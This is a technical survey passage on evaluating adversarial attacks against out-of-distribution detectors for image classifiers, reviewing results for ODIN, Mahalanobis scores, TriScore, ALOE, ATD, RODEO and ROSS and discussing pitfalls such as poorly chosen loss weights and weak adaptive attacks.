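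Random noise has no content to preserve, so an attacker who starts from noise can make larger changes and will succeed more often. The same holds when only part of the scene matters. In a test on traffic signs, Sehwag and colleagues allowed changes of any size within the area of a made-up sign. A classifier classified the printed signs as their target traffic sign 95.2% of the time.

Some limit is still necessary, because otherwise the attacker could replace the OOD input with an ordinary ID image, which a detector at the usual threshold accepts 95% of the time.

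### ODIN and a confidence-calibrated classifier

Sehwag and colleagues attacked two detectors that were then among the best, both for CIFAR-10 classifiers. ODIN computes the maximum softmax probability after moving the input a small step towards higher confidence and dividing the logits by a large temperature $T$, here 1,000. At such a high temperature the exponentials are almost linear, and with $K$ classes the score is roughly

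$$S_{\text{ODIN}}(x)\approx\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{f_{\max}(x)-\bar f(x)}{T}\right)$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the top logit and $\bar f$ the average logit. ODIN therefore ranks inputs mainly by how far the top logit exceeds the average. The other detector, a confidence-calibrated classifier, learns during training to give nearly equal probabilities to synthetic images that lie just outside the training data. It then flags any input on which its confidence is low.

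The attack ran 100 steps of PGD to raise the classifier's confidence in a randomly chosen class, which also widens the gap that ODIN measures. It didn't need a special term for either detector because both look for low confidence. The table gives the percentage of attacked images that each detector accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of ID images. This is FPR95, although the paper calls it the false negative rate.

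| Starting images | ODIN, budget 8/255 | ODIN, budget 16/255 | Calibrated, budget 8/255 | Calibrated, budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 97.4 | 46.4 | 47.5 |
| VOC12 photographs | 74.4 | 97.4 | 47.1 | 47.2 |
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 98.7 | 42.5 | 45.4 |
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 99.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Random noise | 0 | 4.2 | 20.9 | 21.9 |

Before the attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images from every OOD collection. At the larger attack budget, it missed nearly all of the images except the noise.

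The result for noise images depended on the network. The table shows ODIN on a DenseNet, which classifies 95.2% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. On a wide residual network with 95.1% accuracy, ODIN accepted close to 100% of the attacked noise images. A tester who tried only the DenseNet might have concluded that noise is a poor starting point for an attack.

The calibrated classifier did much better, but its results look suspicious. Doubling the budget raised the acceptance rate by at most three points, and even an attack with no limit on the change didn't get close to 100%. An unlimited attacker could submit a real CIFAR-10 image, so the search must have missed inputs the detector would accept. Sehwag and colleagues suspect uninformative gradients, the gradient masking described earlier. They also point out that BPDA wouldn't help, because the trained network itself produces the poor gradients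 and there is no separate preprocessing step to replace.

These experiments give an upper bound on a detector's robustness. At a budget of 16/255, ODIN can stop at most 2.6% of the attacked ImageNet images. The bound also holds at larger budgets, which allow all the same changes, but not at smaller ones. For the calibrated classifier, the bound may be far above its true robustness.

### Large pre-trained models

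Detectors improved considerably once researchers built them on models pretrained on huge image collections. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested whether they had also become harder to attack. The main task used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, which have different classes but similar-looking photographs. People separate the two with an AUROC of about 96%, and a large vision transformer with a Mahalanobis score reached 97.98%.

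Fort also tested a detector based on CLIP, the vision-language model described earlier. It scores an image by taking the image's highest similarity to any ID class name and subtracting its highest similarity to any OOD class name. The detector needs no training on either collection, but someone has to name the likely kinds of OOD input in advance.

The attack started from 128 CIFAR-10 images and took 30 gradient-sign steps on the detector's own score. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, with changes to each pixel value limited to 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR budget. The attack left in-distribution images unchanged.

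| Score | OOD images | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | CIFAR-10 | 94.28 | 27.48 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.98 | 41.33 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 97.11 | 71.84 |
| CLIP | CIFAR-10 | 94.68 | Below 10 |
| Mahalanobis | SVHN | 99.40 | 34.47 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | SVHN | 97.19 | 43.22 |

After the attack, most of these detectors usually scored an OOD image as more normal than an ID one. House numbers from SVHN look nothing like CIFAR-100 photographs. They were easier to detect than CIFAR-10 images before the attack, but had lower AUROCs after it. Good performance on natural OOD data therefore didn't carry over to attacked data.

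The relative Mahalanobis score lost the least on CIFAR-10. On SVHN its advantage over the ordinary Mahalanobis score shrank from about 30 points to about nine. Fort chose the step size arbitrarily and used the same one throughout, so part of the advantage may come from how well the step size suited each score.

A stronger attack at the same budget probably exists. Fort recorded the score during the search and took its value when the largest change to any pixel value reached 1/255, rather than stopping each pixel at that limit as PGD does. Pixels that had changed direction by then had not used their full allowance.

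Averaging the scores of two networks helped somewhat. The attacker then follows the gradient of the average, and a change that makes the image look normal to one network may do little to the other. With the Mahalanobis score, AUROC fell to 56.14% and 54.94% when the two networks were attacked alone, but to 68.67% when they were attacked as a pair. With the relative score, the pair's AUROC fell from 97.69% to 78.64%, a loss of 19.05 points (the paper's table misprints it as 9.05). By the bell-curve approximation used earlier, an AUROC near 79% means catching roughly 31% of attacked images at a 5% false-alarm rate. Fort recommends both measures as a partial fix that takes little effort, and expects safety-critical uses to need something stronger.

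Image resolution mattered more than either measure. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, but the transformer takes images 384 pixels wide, so software enlarges them first. The results in the table come from attacks on the enlarged images, which have 144 times as many pixels to change. When Fort attacked the small images before they were enlarged, the Mahalanobis detector fell only to 93.11% and the relative one to 90.13%. At the same budget of 1/255, the detector therefore looks broken when the enlarged images are attacked but nearly robust when the small ones are. The right test depends on whether the attacker can submit an image at full resolution. Even the higher figures don't show that the detector would survive a normal CIFAR test at 8/255, because 1/255 is a very small budget.

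### Balancing two goals against a recent detector

An attacker may also start with an ID image and try to get it misclassified without the OOD detector flagging it. The attack then needs the classification loss again, which brings the problem of choosing $\lambda$. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, tested their own detector this way and published results for a range of $\lambda$, which show the effect of a bad choice.

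TriScore combines three measurements that it takes from an unchanged classifier and standardises on ID data:

- an energy score, computed after subtracting each class's average logit
- an estimate of how small a change in the late features would close the gap between the top logit and its nearest rivals
- the disagreement between the classifier's outputs for the image, its mirror image and a slightly cropped copy

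For each input, the detector gives more weight to whichever measurement looks most unusual. Gursoy and Mansard compared it with 15 other post-hoc detectors on four ImageNet classifiers, using ten attacks that did not target the detectors. Its average AUROC was the highest on all four classifiers, but still only between 62.11% and 72.04%.

They then gave an attacker full access to the detector. The attack used 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255 on 2,000 images per classifier, without restarts. Differentiating one part of the score would have required second derivatives, so they treated a denominator as constant when computing gradients, a form of BPDA. Before the attack, they checked that this version gave the same distribution of scores on clean images as the original detector.

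The table gives the joint success rate, in per cent, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The last column gives the percentage of the 2,000 images that each classifier got wrong before any attack, calculated from the number it got right.

| Classifier | $\lambda=0$ (ignores the detector) | $\lambda=0.25$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ | $\lambda=4$ | Wrong before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
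| ResNet-50 | 77.0 | 96.0 | 95.3 | 70.7 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 24.4 |
| RegNet | 44.7 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2 | 82.4 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 24.7 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Swin-T | 16.3 | 98.9 | 99.3 | 97.4 | 31.0 | 21.6 | 19.0 |

At the best $\lambda$ for each classifier, between 86.5% and 99.3% of images were both misclassified and accepted. Of the four classifiers, the informed attacker succeeded most often against Swin-T, although the detector-unaware attack had made Swin-T seem the safest to use with TriScore and ResNet-50 the most dangerous.

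A tester who had full knowledge of the detector but ran the informed attack only at $\lambda=4$ would have reported success rates of 15% to 24% and concluded that the detector was nearly unbreakable. Even those rates overstate the attack's effect, because they almost match the shares of images that the classifiers got wrong before the attack. At $\lambda=4$, the attack probably fooled the classifiers on almost no new images.

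The reason lies in how the two gradients combine. Gursoy and Mansard scale each gradient to length one before adding them. Let $\hat u$ be the direction that most quickly raises the classification loss and $\hat v$ the direction that most quickly makes the image look normal to the detector. The attack follows $\hat u+\lambda\hat v$. If $c=\hat u\cdot\hat v$ measures how far the two directions agree, from −1 to 1, the progress on each goal is

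$$\underbrace{(\hat u+\lambda\hat v)\cdot\hat u=1+\lambda c}_{\text{fooling the classifier}}\qquad\underbrace{(\hat u+\lambda\hat v)\cdot\hat v=\lambda+c}_{\text{evading the detector}}$$

An ID image that the classifier gets right already looks normal to the detector. The quickest way to make it look more normal is probably to make it more typical of its own class. That works against misclassification, so $c$ is likely to be negative at the start. With $c=-0.5$ and $\lambda=4$, progress towards fooling the classifier is −1, so each step strengthens the correct classification. With $\lambda=0.25$, progress is 0.875, and the image moves towards another class while looking a little stranger to the detector. Once the image is misclassified, greater confidence in the wrong class tends to make it look more normal, so the two goals conflict less. These numbers are approximate because PGD uses only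 the signs of the combined gradient.

A comparison with the uninformed attack would have exposed the bad setting, because extra knowledge should never lower the success rate. At $\lambda=4$, the informed attack did worse than the uninformed one on three of the four classifiers. On ResNet-50, it did worse even at $\lambda=1$, the natural default.

The best rates in the table are lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve, because Gursoy and Mansard chose one $\lambda$ for all images on a classifier, whereas an attacker can choose it separately for each image. After the attack, the classifiers misclassified at least 99.7% of the images they had originally got right, so detection was the only real obstacle. ViT-B/16 was the hardest case, where 85.1% of those images also evaded TriScore.

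The same altered images evaded five simpler scores, including energy and maximum softmax probability, at least 99% of the time, although the attack hadn't targeted any of them. Gursoy and Mansard therefore claim robustness only against attackers who ignore the detector. Results against these attackers vary widely. At a 5% false-alarm rate, TriScore caught 6.8% of the pooled images from the ten standard attacks on Swin-T. It must have caught about 84% of the images from the $\lambda=0$ attack, if that attack fooled the classifier as often as the informed ones did.

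### A detector that flagged almost everything

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, published in July 2026, studies images that start as in-distribution (ID) and end up unrecognisable. Its attack reverses the usual constraint by requiring the change to be *at least* a given size while the classifier's correct label stays the same. On CIFAR-10 images changed by an $L_2$ distance of about 12, a ResNet-18 still gave the correct label with almost complete confidence. Five volunteers in a pilot recognised about 9% of such images.

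A useful OOD detector should flag these images, since they no longer show anything. Maximum softmax probability and the energy score flagged none of them. A Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them at first. When the attacker added the Mahalanobis distance to the loss with a weight of $\lambda=0.001$, the detector flagged none, and the classifier still gave the original label every time.

This attack also failed when the weight $\lambda$ was too large. The share of images that kept their label fell from 99% at $\lambda=0.02$ to 77% at 0.05 and 11% at 1. But for TriScore, $\lambda=1$ worked well on three classifiers. A suitable $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the losses or gradients it multiplies, so a tester can't take a working value from another paper.

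One variant, which computes a separate covariance matrix for each class instead of sharing one among all classes, appeared to resist attack. As mentioned earlier, this detector flagged every attacked image, but it also flagged 77% of normal images because its threshold was set on the same data used to compute its matrices.

The arithmetic of covariance matrices explains how this can happen. Suppose a class has $n$ examples with $d$ features, and the detector estimates the mean and covariance from them. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of those same examples is then always

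$$\frac{d(n-1)}{n}$$

whatever the data look like, because the matrix has adapted to them. For fresh examples from the same bell-shaped distribution, the expected value is

$$\frac{d(n^2-1)}{n(n-d-2)}$$

With 512 features and 1,000 examples used to fit the covariance matrix, the average squared Mahalanobis distance is about 512 for those examples and 1,054 for fresh ones. A threshold that accepts 95% of the original examples would be about 548, so the detector would flag nearly every fresh image, attacked or not. With 10,000 examples, the averages are about 512 and 540. A matrix shared by ten classes can use ten times as many examples as a separate matrix for each class, which greatly reduces the problem.

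The study then set every threshold on separate clean images and repeated the attacks. The table gives the percentage of images flagged.

| Images | Shared covariance, last features | Per-class covariance, last features | Mahalanobis, earlier layer | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Attack that ignores detectors | 100 | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Attack on the shared-covariance detector | 0 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
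| Attack on shared-covariance detectors at both layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack designed for the shared-covariance detector completely evaded the per-class detector, which had appeared resistant, even though the attack included no term for the per-class score. Detection at the earlier layer still caught 22% of those images, much as earlier layers had caught the batches that Kaya and colleagues matched only at the penultimate layer. Adding the earlier layer to the loss reduced its detection rate to zero as well, and the classifier still gave every image its original label.

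The nearest-neighbour detector missed all the images even when the attack ignored it, so the informed attacks did not cause the zeros in its column. The Mahalanobis detector's success against the attack that ignored it depended on the network. On a small vision transformer it flagged only 43% of that attack's images, and the informed attack reduced this to zero at $\lambda=0.001$.

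## Out-of-distribution detectors trained to resist attack

Most of the detectors attacked above ran alongside networks trained without attacked images. A defender can add such images to the training set. Some detectors built this way keep part of their accuracy when an attacker targets them directly, although several early ones did so only in weak tests.

### Training on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the standard defence for classifiers. It runs PGD on each training image and trains the network to give the altered image its correct label. The training images are all in-distribution, so the network learns nothing about attacked OOD inputs. Outlier exposure partly addresses this by training the classifier to give every class the same probability on auxiliary outliers, such as assorted photographs from the web.

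Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, combined the two techniques in a method called ALOE. They had two attacks in mind. One alters a picture of a mailbox until the detector accepts it, and the classifier may then call it a stop sign. The other alters a real stop sign until the detector flags it, so that a vehicle fails to act on it. ALOE trains the network's parameters $\theta$ against both:

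$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}-\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\Big]+w\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(i\mid x+\delta)\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second is smallest when all $K$ classes get equal probability. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.3, and it rises to 6.1 if the network gives one class 99% and splits the rest evenly. PGD searches for the change to each outlier that makes the network most confident, and training then reduces that confidence. Chen and colleagues set the weight $w$ to 0.5.

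They also trained networks with only some of these ingredients, which shows what each one adds. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 with maximum softmax probability as the score. The attack targeted that score on both ID and OOD images, with a budget of 1/255.

| Training | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61 | 10.34 |
| Outlier exposure | 98.54 | 25.13 |
| Adversarial training on ID images | 87.23 | 66.73 |
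| Adversarial training on ID images, unaltered outliers | 97.76 | 78.39 |
| ALOE | 98.34 | 91.26 |

Training with outliers alone gave excellent results on clean images but almost no protection against attack. Attacking the outliers during training, instead of showing them unaltered, improved the score under attack by 13 points. The attacker's perturbation budget was tiny, though, and at a budget of 4/255 ALOE's AUROC fell to 75.52%.

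Two related methods each use only part of this training. ATOM (2021), by the same five researchers, selects informative outliers and is designed to be robust only on OOD inputs. OSAD (2020) uses no outliers. It adversarially trains the network on ID images, adds layers that remove noise from the features, and trains the network to reconstruct the clean image from its attacked version. Its designers hoped that learning more about image content would also help the network detect unfamiliar content.

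### The 2022 re-examination

Azizmalayeri and colleagues found three faults in earlier tests of these detectors. Some researchers had attacked the classifier instead of the detector, some had limited perturbations to as little as 1/255, and some had left the in-distribution images unattacked.

OSAD's original test had the first fault, which made the detector look much more robust than it was. Attacking the classifier reduced its accuracy to 41.9% but barely lowered the detector's AUROC, from 82.7% to 81.3%. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked the detector's score on the same ID images, AUROC fell to 54.4%, while the classifier's accuracy was still 77.7%.

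They then attacked the scores of many methods with PGD at 8/255, the budget they had trained the defences for. The table gives AUROC (%) for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight OOD datasets. HAT is a variant of adversarial training that loses less clean accuracy, and OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the logits.

| Method and score | Clean | ID attacked | OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
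| Ordinary vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training, Mahalanobis | 77.1 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 23.2 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| ALOE, maximum softmax | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD (their own method) | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

When the attack changed both the in-distribution and the OOD images, every method except ATD did worse than the 50% AUROC that a detector would keep under any attack by giving all inputs the same score. ATOM fell below 50% even when only the OOD images changed, which is the attack it was meant to withstand. HAT did best among the older methods, although it was trained without outliers.

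The last column is much harsher than the others because attacking both ID and OOD images effectively doubles the attacker's budget. Suppose every ID image scores 10, every OOD image scores 6, and an attack can move any score by 3. If the attacker lowers only the ID scores, to 7, they still exceed 6. If the attacker raises only the OOD scores, to 9, they are still below 10. AUROC is 100% in both cases. If the attacker does both, the ID images score 7 and the OOD images score 9, so AUROC is zero.

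Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider it more realistic to attack either the ordinary inputs or the OOD inputs, not both. Someone who wants a bad input accepted can alter that input but not the ordinary inputs that set the threshold. The relevant results for this attacker are those with only OOD images attacked, where nearly half of the older combinations of training method and score stayed above 50%. These were still poor detectors, but "worse than chance" describes the results of attacks on both, and it also depends on the attack budget. At 4/255, seven of the 26 older combinations stayed above 50% with both attacked, and HAT with OpenMax reached 63.3%.

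### How ATD works

ATD separates the detector from the classifier. A network pretrained with HAT turns each image into features $f(x)$, and a second network, the discriminator $D$, outputs a number near 1 for ID features and near 0 for anything else. A third network, the generator $G$, turns random numbers $z$ into fake features that try to fool the discriminator. The training objective is

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\log\min_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\log\big(1-\max_{\delta}D(f(x+\delta))\big)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_z\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

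PGD lowers the discriminator's output on ID images and raises it on real outliers. The researchers used photographs of food as the real outliers and set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5. They left the fake features unattacked because the generator already works against the discriminator and a further attack would make training unstable.

The generator produces features instead of whole images because features are easier to imitate, so it can cover a wider range of possible outliers. The method depends heavily on the robust feature network. Replacing it with an ordinarily trained one lowered AUROC with both sides attacked from 69.3% to 2.9%, because an attacker who can move the features freely can defeat almost any discriminator that uses them.

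ATD passed several checks that a detector relying on gradient masking might fail. Its results levelled off after about 50 attack steps, and the main test used 100. Switching to AutoAttack lowered AUROC only from 69.3% to 68.8% when both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked. Changes made against seven other models and transferred to ATD were much weaker than direct attacks, as expected without gradient masking, and left AUROC at 86.5% or more. The warning by Tramèr and colleagues about using AutoAttack on detectors matters less here, because an attack on ATD's score alone has a single goal.

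This is far better evidence than a test on the classifier, but the protection is partial. Under the bell-curve approximation used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 86.2% on attacked OOD images catches roughly 46% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with about 72% of unaltered OOD images.

### A thousand steps of PGD

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) retested these methods in *RODEO*, using 1,000 steps of PGD from each of ten random starting points. They attacked both ID and OOD images with perturbations of up to 8/255 and averaged the results over nine OOD collections. Their own detector, also called RODEO, has an extra class for outliers, and its score comes from the network's output for that class.

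| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, maximum softmax | 99.5 | 0.0 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| ATOM | 82.7 | 24.4 | 91.6 | 3.6 |
| ALOE | 97.8 | 5.0 | 79.3 | 24.9 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 69.1 | 87.7 | 54.8 |
| RODEO | 93.2 | 69.5 | 88.1 | 64.7 |

The CIFAR-10 figures for ATOM and ALOE are probably swapped, though both methods fail either way. In the 2022 tests, ATOM scored 98.3% on clean inputs and 6.7% under attack, and the CIFAR-100 figures fit that pattern too.

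ATD performed almost as well under the longer attack, which suggests that 100 steps were enough for this kind of search. The result isn't independent, since three of the researchers behind ATD also worked on RODEO. A thousand steps also can't compensate for a poorly chosen loss, as the re-tests of the 2020 defences showed.

Mirzaei and colleagues also ran two attacks besides PGD on RODEO, AutoAttack and Adaptive Auto Attack, and no attack was strongest in every test. On CIFAR-100, AUROC was 65.3% under AutoAttack, 64.7% under PGD and 63.2% under Adaptive Auto Attack. In a test on ImageNet photographs with one class at a time as the normal data, AUROC was 76.8% under AutoAttack, and 73.5% and 72.4% under the other two. Reporting only AutoAttack, which has a reputation as the stricter test, would have overstated the detector's robustness on ImageNet by more than four points. The lowest result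 is the one to report, because an attacker can run all three attacks and keep whichever works.

### The choice of training outliers

RODEO improves on ATD by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which is too small to matter. The improvement is much larger on data that look unlike everyday photographs, because RODEO makes outliers to suit the normal data.

The method finds words close in meaning to each ID label, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds faulty versions such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to an ID image and uses an image generator to remove the noise while CLIP steers the picture towards the new words. A filter discards any result that still matches the original label too well. The defender must therefore be able to name what the normal images show.

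Mirzaei and colleagues trained the same detector with different outliers and tested it treating one class at a time as normal. Each cell below gives AUROC, in per cent, before and after a PGD attack on both the normal and the outlier test images. The attack budget was 8/255 for the small images and 2/255 for the larger head scans.

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST digits | Head CT scans | Average of six datasets |
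|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 54.8 / 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 76.6 / 36.5 |
| Generated by RODEO | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

ImageNet photographs work as well as generated outliers for training a detector on CIFAR-10, which also consists of photographs, but they are useless under attack when the detector is trained on head scans. A hospital that trains its detector with these photographs therefore can't expect the robustness measured on CIFAR-10.

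A simple model explains part of this. Suppose ID inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0 and test-time OOD inputs follow one centred at 3, both with standard deviation 1. A detector trained with outliers centred at 3 puts its boundary halfway, at 1.5. An attacker who can move each OOD input by 0.5 gets 16% of them accepted as ID. If the training outliers are centred at 6, the boundary is at 3, and the same attacker gets 69% accepted. *RODEO* proves more generally that the error under attack grows as the training outliers move away from the ID data.

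However, the model doesn't fully explain the experiments, which measured losses in AUROC. Moving the boundary from 1.5 to 3 doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC would stay the same, and a threshold set on ID data would repair the damage. Training on distant outliers probably also leads the network to learn the wrong features, since it can distinguish noise from a head scan without learning anything about heads. A second theorem in the paper covers training outliers that lack variety. If they all lie on one side of the normal data, a straight boundary accepts OOD inputs on the opposite side.

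This matters more with an attacker present, because the defender picks the training outliers first and the attacker then picks what to submit. Averages over OOD collections don't reflect that advantage. In the 2022 tests, HAT with OpenMax averaged 64.8% with OOD images attacked, but an attacker free to choose would start with bird photographs, where it scored 53.7%. Its highest result was 70.7%, on indoor and outdoor scenes.

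### What robustness costs on clean inputs

Training with ALOE at a budget of 1/255 reduced classification accuracy slightly. Chen and colleagues report a drop from 94.08% to 93.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.26% to 71.62% on CIFAR-100. At 8/255, most methods in the 2022 comparison had clean AUROCs between about 60% and 90% on CIFAR-10, whereas the ordinary vision transformer reached 99.5%. Part of that gap exists because the transformer is a stronger network.

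Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many OOD inputs come from an attacker. If a share $p$ of them are attacked and ID inputs are left alone, AUROC is a weighted average of the clean and attacked figures. For the vision transformer and ATD on CIFAR-10, in per cent, these are

$$99.5-50.0\,p\qquad\text{and}\qquad 94.3-8.1\,p$$

The two detectors perform equally well at $p\approx0.12$, so ATD is the better choice when more than about one in eight OOD inputs is an attack at 8/255. The transformer is the better choice for a defender who expects only accidental OOD inputs.

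ATD's high clean score also depends on the task. Mirzaei and colleagues split the classes of CIFAR-10 into known and unknown ones, so that the OOD images came from the same collection as the ID images. ATD's clean AUROC was then 49.0%, no better than guessing, compared with 79.6% for RODEO and 96.8% for a vision transformer. On MVTecAD, which contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects, RODEO's clean AUROC was 61.5%, compared with 99.6% for PatchCore, which has no defence. Under attack, both did far worse than chance, with RODEO scoring 14.9% and PatchCore 6.5%.

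### Smoothing instead of retraining

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, tried to avoid the cost of retraining. Their detector, ROSS, works on a finished network. It makes 25 copies of an input, adds different random noise to each, and computes an existing score such as maximum softmax probability on every copy. It then takes the median $m$ of those scores and their typical distance $d$ from the median. On ID images the scores should vary less, so ROSS rewards stability, but only for inputs whose median exceeds a threshold $t$ that 95% of ID images pass:

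$$S_{\text{ROSS}}=\begin{cases}m & m\le t\\[0.5ex] m+b\,\dfrac{m-t}{d} & m>t\end{cases}$$

The constant $b$ was 0.05. With a score based on distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, ROSS raised AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 17.86% to 58.81% when the OOD images were attacked at 8/255.

The attack behind that figure used the gradient of the underlying score and left out the noise, the median and the stability bonus. Stoica and colleagues also attacked ROSS itself, averaging gradients over five randomly noised copies with a budget of 4/255. This attack was weaker, leaving AUROC about three points higher. They conclude that the simpler attack is the right test because, at this noise level, the plain gradient gives a more precise direction than a noisy average.

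That argument has some force, but the experiment doesn't settle it. As with TriScore at the wrong $\lambda$, an informed attack that does worse than a simpler one was probably poorly designed. Five copies give only a rough estimate of the average gradient. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred copies would have less than a quarter of the error of five.

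In this formula, the score always falls on the same side of $t$ as $m$ does, so with $t$ as the threshold, the stability bonus never changes whether ROSS accepts an input. An attacker who wants an OOD input accepted can therefore ignore $d$ and only raise the median, which seems easier. A suitable attack would draw many noisy copies of the input, keep them fixed and push up their scores together, much as Carlini and Wagner did against the dropout detector. Stoica and colleagues' gradient attack degraded ROSS at a budget of 8/255, so their finding that black-box attacks couldn't reliably do so within that budget adds little.

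Even if the simpler attack were the strongest possible, ROSS would offer limited protection. Where its AUROC was 58.81%, it accepted 81.99% of attacked OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Adding more noise doesn't solve this. The table gives ROSS's AUROC (%) on CIFAR-10 with another base score, GEN.

| Noise level | No attack | OOD attacked, 4/255 | OOD attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
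| 0.025 | 91.15 | 55.65 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 66.65 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 71.62 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 57.21 | 50.46 |

At the highest noise level, the attack lowers accuracy by only eight points, mainly because the detector's accuracy is already low without the attack. A small drop under attack is therefore a sign of a good detector only if the clean score is high.

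## Attackers who know less, and whether full knowledge is a fair assumption

Most of the informed attacks so far used the detector's own parameters, such as its class means or network weights. An attacker outside the organisation that runs the detector usually lacks these parameters, but can build a substitute detector and attack that, or send inputs to the real system and learn from its outputs.

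### Substitutes and queries

To build a substitute, the attacker trains their own detector by the same method on similar data. They then attack the copy with full knowledge and submit the result to the real system. The attack transfers if the two detectors agree closely enough, so the attacker aims well past the substitute's boundary to leave room for disagreement. The CW attack has a setting for this. For a target class $t$ and logits $Z$, it minimises

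$$\ell(x')=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z(x')_i-Z(x')_t,\;-\kappa\Big)$$

With $\kappa=0$, the search stops as soon as the target class's score matches the highest score among the other classes. With $\kappa=10$, it continues until the target's score is 10 higher, which requires a larger change to the image. The attack then works on the real network unless the target's lead there is smaller by 10 or more.

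A query attack needs no copy. The attacker finds an input near the boundary between accepted and flagged, and submits $n$ versions of it, each moved slightly in a random direction $u_i$. If $s_i$ is 1 for an accepted version and −1 for a flagged one, the average

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,u_i$$

points roughly in the direction that makes the input look more normal. On a 32-by-32 colour image with a locally flat boundary, 100 queries give a direction whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is about 0.14, and 10,000 queries raise it to about 0.82. An attacker with the detector's parameters gets the exact direction from one computation.

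Queries can also reveal the attacker. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, point out that random queries used to copy a classifier resemble none of its classes, so an anomaly detector should catch them even if many automated accounts send a few each. They acknowledge that queries based on real data are subtler and leave detecting them to future work.

### How well substitutes worked in 2017

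Carlini and Wagner used MNIST to test attacks that use a substitute model against several of their ten detectors. For the detector by Grosse and colleagues, which adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, they trained the defender's network on one half of the training data and the attacker's copy on the other. Attacks developed on the copy succeeded against the defender's network 98% of the time.

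The same procedure also succeeded 98% of the time against a network with no detector, with an average distortion of 5.1 compared with 5.3 for the defended network. Because this detector is part of the classifier, the attacker had access to neither. The detector added almost nothing to the difficulty of a transfer attack, but not having the classifier meant that the attacker needed much more distortion.

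The table compares the distortion in each test with that of an attack on a network or detector whose parameters the attacker had.

| Detector | Did the attacker have the real classifier? | Success rate | Extra distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 98% | 149% |
| Grosse and colleagues | No | 98% | 135% |
| Dropout | No | 98% | 15% |
| Metzen and colleagues | Yes | 98% | 28% |
| Kernel density | Yes | Succeeded, no rate given | None |

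Without the extra distortion, success fell to 90% for the dropout detector and 84% for Metzen and colleagues' detector. The dropout figure is low because the full-knowledge attack already had to work on many random versions of the network. Carlini and Wagner credit the defence for making an attack with full knowledge nearly as hard as one without it.

The last two rows come closest to the case of an attacker who has the classifier's weights but not the detector. When the detector's parameters were kept secret, that attacker needed 28% more distortion in one case and no more in the other. The images are all small grey digits, though, and substitutes may agree less well on more varied data.

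### What in-distribution data is worth

For the kernel-density detector, the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker used the other 5% to build their own density estimate. The attack still needed no more distortion than one with full knowledge.

A small share of the training data can be enough because the density score is an average over training images, and the error of an average depends on the size of the sample, however large the full collection is. Five per cent of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 3,000, or about 300 per digit. If the standard deviation of the terms in the average is about equal to their mean, 300 of them give an estimate with a typical error of about 6%. If only one image in a hundred is close enough to contribute, the typical error rises to 57%, and the attacker needs more data or a larger safety margin.

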